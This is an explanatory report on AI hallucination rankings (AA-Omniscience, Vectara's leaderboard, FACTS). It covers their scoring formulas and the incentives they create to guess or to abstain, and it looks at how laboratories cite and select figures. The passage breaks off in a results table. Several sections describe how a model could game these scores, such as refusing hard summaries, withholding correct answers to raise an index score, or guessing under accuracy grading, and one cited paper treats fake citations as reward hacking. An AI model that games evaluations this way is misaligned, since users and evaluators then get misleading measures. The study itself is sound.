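# What Public Hallucination Rankings Do to AI Laboratories and Their Models

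## What do hallucination rankings measure, and who publishes them?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones. Researchers call these hallucinations. A hallucination ranking is a public table that orders models by how often they hallucinate. Its publisher gives every model the same questions or tasks, decides which responses contain errors, calculates a score from those decisions, and adds new models as laboratories release them. Buyers use these tables to help choose AI products. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results, says thousands of enterprises consult its website daily for this purpose.

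Three well-known rankings are AA-Omniscience, run by Artificial Analysis; the Hallucination Leaderboard, run by the software company Vectara; and FACTS, created by Google. They set different tasks and treat refusals to answer differently, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

### Recall, faithfulness and abstention

A model can hallucinate by stating something false about the world or by going beyond a document it was told to stick to. Closed-book recall is the ability to answer factual questions from memory, without search or documents. Faithfulness means saying only what a supplied document supports. For example, if a model summarizes a company's annual report and includes a profit figure that does not appear in the report, the summary is unfaithful even if the figure is correct. A summary that repeats a mistake from the report is still faithful, even though it is false.

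A model that is good at staying within a document is not necessarily good at answering from memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on both. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same on staying within a document, at 69.9% and 69.0%, but on questions from memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 30.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro 76.4%.

Researchers define hallucination in different ways. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) criticizes these inconsistent definitions and proposes separating hallucination from factuality. Under its definition, a model hallucinates when its output departs from its training data or from the text it was given, so a model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. Public rankings use the term more loosely, for any statement that a model presents as fact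 and that is either false or unsupported by the source supplied.

A model that does not know an answer can also abstain, which means declining to give one. Scoring formulas differ mainly in whether they count an abstention as a failure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the grades with a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct because it rounds the value to a whole number, and "28.0" is incorrect. A model that says it would need to check a reliable source to be certain is graded as not having attempted the question.

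Graders need a rule for telling an answer from an abstention. In one of the grading examples, a model says it does not know who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment, then adds that it could have been either of two people, one of whom is correct. The grader's instructions treat this as an abstention.

### The formulas

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones, a the number of abstentions and N the total. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It answers 50 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and declines the other 20.

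| Measure | Formula | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 50% |
| Answer rate | (c + p + i) / N | 80% |
| Error rate among attempted questions | i / (c + p + i) | 37.5% |
| Hallucination rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it | i / (p + i + a) | 60% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N | 20 |

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out every correct answer. The 60% means that, of the 50 questions the model failed to get right, it answered 30 wrongly instead of declining. The share of all its answers that were false is the 37.5%. Jackson and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, which works out at about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions.

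Accuracy is the same whether a model answers a question wrongly or declines to answer it. If the invented model had declined all 50 of the questions it could not answer, its accuracy would still be 50%, but its hallucination rate would fall to zero and its net score would rise to 50. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model can score zero either by giving as many wrong answers as right ones or by never answering.

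Vectara also publishes a "hallucination rate", but it uses a different denominator, dividing the number of faulty summaries by the number of summaries the model produced. If the invented model received 100 articles, refused 20 and wrote 30 faulty summaries, its rate would be 37.5%. The other publisher's formula would give 60% for the same behavior.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience tests closed-book recall. Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. The company chose economically important fields where people increasingly use language models.

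An automated agent, running on GPT-5, writes the questions. It draws facts from authoritative publications, such as official technical documentation, and turns each into a question with one short answer. It then rewrites or discards ambiguous questions. For instance, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The company also tests the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set is hard. The scores therefore reflect how models behave on questions that only an expert would be expected to answer, and give little indication of how often a model errs on everyday ones.

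During the test, the model has no search tool or documents. It is instructed to give just the answer, and to be clear if it does not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model then compares each response with the reference answer and assigns one of the four grades. The grading can be strict. For example, if a question asks for a software version and the reference answer is "1.5.0", a response of "1.5" is graded incorrect.

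Artificial Analysis (2025) said it penalizes wrong answers because other tests give a model, and the laboratory training it, a reason to attempt every question. The company does not want the penalty everywhere, because it thinks a failed attempt can still be useful when a model is writing new code, whereas an invented fact helps nobody.

The current version of AA-Omniscience, v1.1, dates from October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions, and its scores are not directly comparable with those of the first version. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna has replaced a Google model as the automatic judge. The results also count toward the company's Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages nine tests with fixed weights. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%.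 The net score, which heads the AA-Omniscience page, is not itself part of the index.

Artificial Analysis earns its money from the industry it ranks. Its subscription page, *Access the world's leading insights on AI*, offers data and reports at $417 per seat per month, and advice and custom testing for larger clients. It also invites laboratories to contact it about private benchmarking and launch support. Under its independence policy, providers cannot pay for results, changes of method or a listing, but the company can still sell services to laboratories whose models it scores.

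Another possible bias is that GPT-5 wrote the questions, so their wording may suit models of the same family. Jackson and colleagues raise this and suggest using several models in future. Even with any such advantage, OpenAI's models ranked below Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, which led at launch with a net score of 4.8.

### Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard

Vectara's ranking tests faithfulness. The company introduced the current version in late 2025, with more than 7,700 articles that it does not publish. They cover ten subjects, including law, medicine, finance and sport, and run up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). About half are simple and half complex. Vectara's example of a simple text is a first-person news feature about panic attacks, and its example of a complex one is a passage from a chip manual about the pins that set a device's start-up mode.

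The procedure has three steps:

- The model receives an article, with instructions to summarise it using only the information in it, to infer nothing, and to keep within a fifth of the original length. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a set sentence: "I am unable to summarize this text."
- A detector gives each summary a score between 0 and 1 for its consistency with the article. The detector is Vectara's own, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model or HHEM. Any score below 0.5 marks the summary as a hallucination.
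- Vectara divides the number of marked summaries by the number of articles that the model did summarise.

The detector classifies each summary as a whole, so a long summary with one invented detail can count the same as one that is mostly invented. The calculation excludes refusals, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing to summarise difficult articles. Vectara therefore shows the answer rate in a separate column. Its launch charts included only models that had summarised at least 95% of the articles.

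Vectara sells HHEM, its hallucination detector, and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and the post that introduced the new ranking ends by inviting readers to buy them. The company gains when customers believe that hallucination is common and that its detector finds it. That interest does not obviously favour one laboratory over another, but Vectara has also ranked a model of its own. In August 2025, an earlier version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* placed the company's Mockingbird-2-Echo fifth, with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. Vectara had designed the test and scored it with its own detector.

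### FACTS

FACTS covers both recall and faithfulness. It consists of four tests, each with a public and a private set of questions:

- **Parametric** tests closed-book recall with 2,104 questions of the kind people type into a search engine, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Every answer is in Wikipedia. The designers kept only questions that five freely downloadable models had all got wrong.
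- **Search** has 1,884 questions that call for several look-ups. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers. Every model uses the same search engine.
- **Multimodal** asks about images. To be correct, a response must include the essential facts that a human annotator listed and must contradict none of the known ones.
- **Grounding** tests faithfulness. The model answers a request using only a supplied document of up to 32,000 tokens.

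The score on each test is accuracy, so an abstention counts the same as an error. The FACTS Score is the plain average of the four accuracies. At launch, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on Grounding, 46.1% on Multimodal, 76.4% on Parametric and 83.8% on Search, for a FACTS Score of 68.8. Cheng and colleagues also report how often each model declined to answer and how often it was right when it did answer, but the FACTS Score includes neither figure. The invented model from the table above would be right on 62.5% of the questions it attempted but still score 50.

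A model cannot raise its Grounding score by giving vague answers, because automatic judges count them as inaccurate even when the document supports them. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell, a model could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports this reply, but the reply doesn't explain why revenue fell.

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) announced a ranking run by Kaggle, which holds the private questions, tests the models and hosts the table. This gives the ranking only limited separation from Google DeepMind, because Google owns Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. Aaron and Risdal's *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle*, published on Google's company blog, presents the platform's rankings as trustworthy and transparent. Risdal, who leads product work at Kaggle, also co-wrote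 the FACTS paper, which lists senior Google DeepMind staff among its sponsors. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, written for newsrooms, welcomed the test's breadth but warned readers to consider who was doing the measuring.

Google's model came first in Google's test, and the detailed results suggest that the choice of measure helped it on Search but made little difference on Parametric. On Parametric, Gemini 3 Pro led on both accuracy and the share of attempted questions it got right. On Search, it had the highest accuracy, but three Claude models got a higher share of their attempted questions right, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 89.7% against Gemini's 87.6%. The Claude models abstained more, and abstaining earns no credit under the accuracy measure. These results don't show whether the choice of questions favoured Gemini. Some Search questions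 were included because an earlier Gemini model had failed them, which would work against Google's models if it had any effect.

### The standings

In the FACTS launch table from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first with 68.8, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1 and GPT-5 with 61.8. In March 2026 the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported a new leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 67.71. That score is lower than Gemini 3 Pro's at launch, which suggests that Kaggle had either rescored the older model or removed it from the live table.

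When Vectara launched its new dataset in late 2025, a small and cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ranked first with a hallucination rate of 3.3%. Several of the most capable models of the time did much worse. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer generations since, so these figures are a poor guide to the models on sale in December 2026.

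In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The best net score a year earlier was 4.8. The questions have changed since then, but that does not explain the rise, because most models score lower on the new set.

The column for hallucination rate has different leaders. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates, at about 4%. Third place, at 8%, went to LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters by its name, tiny by current standards. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best net score and answered far more questions correctly than most models, but more than half of its remaining responses were wrong answers. Its hallucination rate can be estimated from its other two figures. If it got 79 questions in 100 right and its net score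 was 67, it got about 12 of the other 21 wrong, which is a rate of about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding.

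## When does a score reward guessing, and when does it reward declining?

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess or decline. Which choice has the higher expected score depends on the scoring formula and on p, the probability that the guess would be right. Most formulas have a break-even value of p, above which the model does better by guessing and below which it does better by declining.

### Break-even points

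When a benchmark is scored by accuracy, a correct answer earns one point, while wrong answers and abstentions earn nothing. A guess with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post, gives the example of a model that does not know someone's birthday. Naming a random date gives it a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while admitting that it does not know gives it no chance. FACTS ranks models by accuracy, so it rewards this kind of guess.

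If a wrong answer instead loses k points and a right answer still gains one, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). The net score on AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, so its break-even point is 50%. A penalty of three points would raise it to 75%, and a penalty of nine points to 90%.

A model that declines every question gets a net score of zero, which can be a good result on a hard test. When AA-Omniscience launched, only three models scored above zero, according to Jackson and colleagues, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

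*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short factual questions. To balance accuracy and caution, the paper scores each model by its F-score, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempts. A model with c correct answers from m attempts at N questions has an F-score of 2c/(N + m). A guess with probability p of being right adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score when p is more than half the current F-score. For example, a model with an F-score of 30% would gain from a guess with a 20% chance of being right. The paper describes this as a loophole and suggests a fixed penalty for wrong answers instead. With a penalty of nine points, none of the models it tested would have scored above zero.

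The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience has no break-even point, because answering a question never lowers it, and a model that never answers has a perfect rate of zero. Take the invented model from the first section, whose rate was 30/50, or 60%. If it attempts one of the questions it had declined and gets it wrong, the rate rises to 31/50, or 62%. If it gets the question right, the rate still rises, to 30/49, or 61.2%, because the number of wrong answers stays at 30 while the number of questions not answered correctly falls from 50 to 49.

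Very small models can therefore do well on this measure. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters judging by its name, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis results page.

| Measure | When answering a doubtful question pays |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | p above 0 |
| F-score | p above half the model's current F-score |
| Net score | p above 50% |
| Score with a penalty of k points | p above k/(1 + k) |
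| Error rate among attempted questions | p above the share of attempts the model currently gets right |
| Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience | Never |

Vectara's ranking has the same kind of break-even point as the error rate among attempted questions.

### The argument of Kalai and colleagues

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argued that the break-even point of zero under accuracy helps explain why models still hallucinate. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, developed the argument and added experiments. The papers explain where false statements come from and why later training fails to remove them.

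Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage tends to produce errors even if the text contains none. They do so by comparing the task of writing a valid statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The judging test is half valid statements from the training text and half errors, drawn evenly from E. Any language model can take this test: it accepts a statement if the probability of its writing that statement is above 1/|E|. Each error that it wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The full result is

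error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. The term |V|/|E| is also small for a question such as a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one.

The misjudgement rate depends on whether the facts follow a pattern. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model can learn only the ones it has seen often enough. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the share of false answers after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

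None of this makes hallucination unavoidable in a finished product, because developers train models further after pretraining, and a model can learn to decline when it does not know the answer. The second half of the argument is that accuracy tests discourage this. Developers use test scores to select data, training methods and models. If the score ignores wrong guesses, a method that replaces them with abstentions looks useless, and it looks harmful if it also replaces a few lucky guesses. Formally, if a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, the best available guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Search tools do not change this, since searches sometimes fail and some questions have no findable answer.

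Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common such grading is. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, averaged several existing tests. The others were SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Nine of the ten tests gave no credit for "I don't know".

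The exception, WildBench, uses an automatic judge to score replies to real users from 1 to 10, but an honest abstention could still score lower than a reply with factual errors. Under the judge's instructions, a reply that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain that this is a poor substitute for counting false answers, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

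The survey covers only ten tests, but their scores got the most attention at the time. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of other tests, some of which accept "I don't know" as the right answer. The authors conclude that publishing more hallucination tests will not be enough as long as developers fall in the better-known rankings when their models guess less, so they want the main tests to change.

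### One pair of models under different measures

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The other figures in this table are calculated from those six.

| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
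| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| F-score | 30% | 24% |
| Error rate among attempted questions | 54% | 76% |
| Hallucination rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it | 33% | 99% |
| Net score | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of three points | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini leads only on accuracy, and a very small penalty for wrong answers erases that lead. If k is the penalty for each wrong answer, the two models tie when 22 − 26k equals 24 − 75k, or at a k of about 0.04. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does even a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good should therefore prefer the newer model. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, both models score below zero, and a model that declined every question would have beaten them.

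The figures don't show whether o4-mini knew more or just guessed more, so Kalai and colleagues ran both models again. With the ordinary prompt, the newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. They then added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%. o4-mini's accuracy barely changed, at 20.2%, which put it behind GPT-5-mini.

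So o4-mini had led because it guessed more. When told to guess in the repeat, GPT-5-mini gained 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones. If its results on the questions it already answered stayed about the same, roughly one in eleven of the extra guesses was right. Declining those questions had lowered its accuracy, but it was the better choice under any penalty above about a tenth of a point for each wrong answer.

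### Open rubrics

The instruction added in that repeat is an example of an open rubric. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state their scoring rule in the prompt, including the penalty for a wrong answer. Some human exams already do this. India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, deducts marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and candidates know the rule when they decide whether to guess.

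A test can state the rule as a penalty or as a reward for abstaining. If a wrong answer costs three points and an abstention earns zero, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The same is true if a wrong answer earns zero and an abstention earns 0.75. The scores differ only in scale. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as two points, which is a slip. The *Nature* article has the correct figure of three.)

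One reason to state the rule in the prompt is fairness. A mistaken guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people a lift can carry, and a model that sees only the question has to infer how much caution the grader expects. One model can be the best at every threshold if the prompt gives the threshold. Otherwise, a cautious model wins under heavy penalties and a bold one under light penalties. AA-Omniscience's prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but not how much better.

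Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would change a developer's choices. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with and without a simple method for reducing hallucination. In this method, the model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise, it declines to answer. The arrows below run from the score without the method to the score with it.

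| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Net score, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

When the prompt didn't state the rule, the method lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it raised every model's net score whether or not the prompt stated the rule, so a penalty alone was enough to make the method worthwhile.

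The improvement in accuracy with the rule stated is weaker evidence than it appears, because the third column tests a different procedure from the others. When the prompt includes the rule that abstaining earns nothing, the method picks the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. The open rubric does separate knowledge from willingness to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 gained nine points of accuracy without the method when prompted to guess.

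All four models were still too confident. When the rule was stated and the penalty was three or nine points, each model scored below zero without the method, so it would have done better by declining every question.

### Objections

An open rubric is useful only if models can follow it, and there is good evidence that many do not. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding one line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line in the prompt and by 5.5 points without it.

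Those models may not have known how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon gave them the probability that a candidate answer was correct (70%, for example) and the scoring rule, then asked whether to submit the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037, so they almost entirely ignored the threshold even when given the probability.

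Larger models do better, though not reliably. The four in the *Nature* case study mostly declined more as the threshold rose. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models rarely declined even under high stated penalties, and their average scores became strongly negative. The scores improved considerably when the researchers afterwards applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence. In Moon's experiments, an outside threshold of this kind also helped at 50%. At 75%, it did worse than the plain "I abstain" line after Moon set it up on one collection of questions and used it on another.

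One reply is that nobody has trained these models to follow such rules, and that a new scoring rule is meant to give developers a reason to. Early attempts at this training have had mixed results. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with stated thresholds, and it did not respond consistently to thresholds outside those examples. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with stated penalties of up to 100 points, at which a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, and then used penalties in training. By Moon's account, a single model trained to adjust to the stated penalty responded weakly, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did well when the penalties were high. If that holds for larger models, a developer must choose one level of caution for each model it trains, and the penalty used in a prominent ranking will have more influence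 on that choice.

Another objection is that a model may state a falsehood either because it has learned that guessing is rewarded or because it cannot tell that it lacks the fact. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment. Their proof shows which behaviour accuracy rewards, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from that reward. OpenAI accepts that tests do not directly cause hallucinations.

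OpenAI released the newer model in the SimpleQA pair even though it scored lower on accuracy than the older one, which suggests that the pressure has limits. The next section covers how far laboratories train for the rankings.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. Ordinary prompts also test whether a model can judge for itself how serious a mistake would be. Sorting answers into right, wrong and declined also leaves out much of what a careful person would say, such as "I would guess 1987, but check". A hedged answer like this is more useful than a refusal, but a grader has to put it in one of the three categories.

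Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, and their argument moves some of the responsibility for hallucination from the companies that train models to the people who write tests. But readers can check the central proof in a few lines without trusting the authors, and the code and questions for the experiments are public.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The index includes a hallucination score in a widely read headline number, which makes it a useful test of the complaint that such scores stay on the margins. It first included AA-Omniscience in version 4.0, in January 2026. VentureBeat reported at the time that accuracy and the hallucination rate each carried 6.25% of the weight. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the weights to 8% for accuracy and 4% for one minus the hallucination rate. Since September they have been 10% and 5%, including in version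 5, released in October.

According to its published methodology, Artificial Analysis enters both figures into the index as plain shares and rescales only one of the nine tests, AA-Briefcase, whose results are chess-style ratings. Raschka (2026), who recalculates the category scores for a public gallery of models, also rescales only that test. AA-Omniscience can therefore contribute up to 15 of the index's 100 points, calculated as ten times the accuracy plus five times one minus the hallucination rate. The calculations below apply these published weights and are not the company's own results.

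A model that never answers has zero accuracy and a zero hallucination rate, so it earns 5 of the 15 points. A model that answers everything and is right half the time earns 5 for accuracy and nothing for its hallucination rate, because every response that was not correct was wrong. The two models therefore score the same on the index, and both have a net score of zero.

The two measures part ways for models that know more. Let u be the share of questions that a model does not answer correctly, and w the share it answers wrongly. Its hallucination rate H is w/u, and its combined score is

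10(1 − u) + 5(1 − w/u)

Suppose the model turns abstentions on a small share d of all questions into correct answers. Accuracy rises by d, which adds 10d points. But u falls by d while w stays the same, so the hallucination rate rises by about wd/u², or Hd/u, which subtracts 5Hd/u points. The loss exceeds the gain when H/u is above 2. So when the hallucination rate is more than twice the share of questions not answered correctly, a model lowers its score by correctly answering a question it would otherwise have declined.

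H cannot exceed 1, so this can happen only to models that already get more than half the questions right. It applies to the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which gets 79% right and about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, well above 42%, which is twice the 21% of questions it doesn't get right. Rounding can't explain a gap that wide. The table shows how different changes would affect its score, per 100 questions.

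| Change | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Points out of 15 | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 12 | 9 | 10.04 | 67 |
| One abstention becomes a right answer | 80 | 12 | 8 | 10.00 | 68 |
| One wrong answer becomes a right answer | 80 | 11 | 9 | 10.25 | 69 |
| One wrong answer becomes an abstention | 79 | 11 | 10 | 10.28 | 68 |
| The model declines all 12 it gets wrong and 28 it gets right | 51 | 0 | 49 | 10.10 | 51 |

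When Fable 5.2 would otherwise answer wrongly, the index rewards it slightly more for declining than for answering correctly. The last row is the most troubling for anyone who uses the index to choose a model. For every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 could withhold 28 correct answers, more than a third of those it now gives, and its index score would still rise slightly if it also stopped giving wrong answers. Its net score would fall by 16.

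The break-even point for a guess also varies by model. If a model attempts a question it would have declined, a right answer changes its score by the amount worked out above, and a wrong answer lowers it by 5/u points for each unit. Setting the average change to zero gives a break-even probability of 1/(1 + 2u − H). This is one in three for a silent model and would be 45% for a model with the SimpleQA results of gpt-5-thinking-mini. For Fable 5.2 the formula gives a number above 1, so no guess would raise its score on average, however likely it is to be right. A model with a hallucination rate of 4%, such as Gemini 4 Argon, gains from additional correct answers unless it already gets more than 98% of the questions right.

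The original weights penalized models that answered often more than the present ones do. Accuracy and the hallucination rate counted equally, so an additional correct answer lowered the score whenever H was above u, rather than above 2u as it does now. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which then had the highest net score of any model. Those figures earned it about 4.1 of the 12.5 points then available, while a model that answered nothing would have earned 6.25. Under the present weights, Gemini's results would earn 6 points, and a model that answered nothing would earn 5.

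There is a reasonable case for reporting the hallucination rate separately. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience depends heavily on how many facts a model has stored, and a buyer may not need a model that knows much. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low accuracy and a low hallucination rate may suit systems that can look facts up, since such models can recognise when to use a search tool. Adding the rate to accuracy as though the two were independent causes the problem. Dividing wrong answers by all questions, instead of by those the model failed to get right, would fix it. With the same weights of 10 and 5, guessing would then break even at a one-in-three chance of being right for every model, and a correct answer would always raise the score.

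In practice, one more correct answer would lower Fable 5.2's index score by only four hundredths of a point. If the model instead turned all 12 of its wrong answers into abstentions and kept its correct ones, it would gain almost 3 points. A gain of that size could change the order at the top, since only one point separated Claude Opus 4.8 from GPT-5.5 in the June index, according to Artificial Analysis. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put more weight on tests with private questions to make the index harder to game. This makes it harder to train on the answers, but a laboratory can still train a model to decline more often without seeing the questions.

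## Do laboratories train and advertise for the rankings?

A laboratory can respond to a ranking by citing it in advertising, choosing which figures to publish, or training its models to score better. There is good evidence that laboratories do the first two, but only indirect evidence that they train for hallucination rankings. No laboratory is known to have said that such a ranking changed how it trained a model or whether it released one.

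### Citing rankings and choosing figures

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the model's April launch post, cites two composite indexes from Artificial Analysis. The post lists AA-Omniscience among the ten tests in the Intelligence Index but gives no score for it, and none of the dozens of results in its tables measures hallucination. It also leaves out Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. According to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, GPT-5.5 led the Intelligence Index but was seventh in Arena's text ranking four days after the launch.

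The hallucination figures OpenAI publishes come from its own tests. The hallucination section of its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document, mentions no outside ranking. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reported the company's figures for a faster model that became the default in ChatGPT. The news site Aigazine reported OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2, a model released in December 2025.

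| Publication | What it reports about false statements | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 system card | 0.8% of claims false; 5.8% of responses with a major error | OpenAI's test, on prompts that resemble ChatGPT use |
| GPT-5.5 launch post | No figure | None |
| GPT-5.5 system card | Claims "23% more likely to be factually correct"; factual errors in 3% fewer responses | OpenAI's test, on chats that users had flagged for errors |
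| GPT-5.5 Instant announcement | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims; 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims | OpenAI's tests, on high-stakes prompts and on flagged chats |

Outsiders cannot repeat a test that uses private conversations, and none of these figures can be compared with a public ranking. OpenAI also says the flagged chats are especially prone to hallucination and do not represent ordinary use.

The two GPT-5.5 figures differ so much because one is based on claims and the other on responses. GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response than GPT-5.4, so each response has more chances to contain an error. Suppose an older model makes 10 claims per response and each has a 5% chance of being false. If the errors are independent, about 40% of its responses contain at least one. If a newer model's claims are 23% less likely to be false, but it makes 12 or 13 per response, about 39% of its responses still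 contain an error. A company that wants to advertise an improvement would do better to count claims, and both figures for GPT-5.5 Instant are based on claims.

The size of an improvement also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. GPT-5.2's rate of false claims was 47% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 27% lower than GPT-5's, because the rate had risen from 1.1% in GPT-5 to 1.5% in GPT-5.1.

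But OpenAI also publishes some unflattering results. In the GPT-5.5 system card, it reported a possible rise in "fabricated facts" on typical ChatGPT prompts, though it suspected that its process for removing personal details had caused false alarms. It also began adjusting scores for length on HealthBench, its test of medical answers, because long answers can raise a score without being more useful. Of the five models compared, GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score (64.2) and the lowest adjusted score (50.9).

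Google took a different approach and created its own ranking, FACTS.

### GPT-5.5 and the models that followed

GPT-5.5 led a widely read index but did not do well on hallucination rankings, which suggests that these rankings do not have a strong effect on training. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported that it had the highest accuracy of any model on AA-Omniscience and a hallucination rate of 86%. The table compares it with its two closest rivals, all at their highest reasoning settings. The numbers of wrong answers and the rivals' accuracies are calculated from the other figures.

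| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37 | 20 | 60 |
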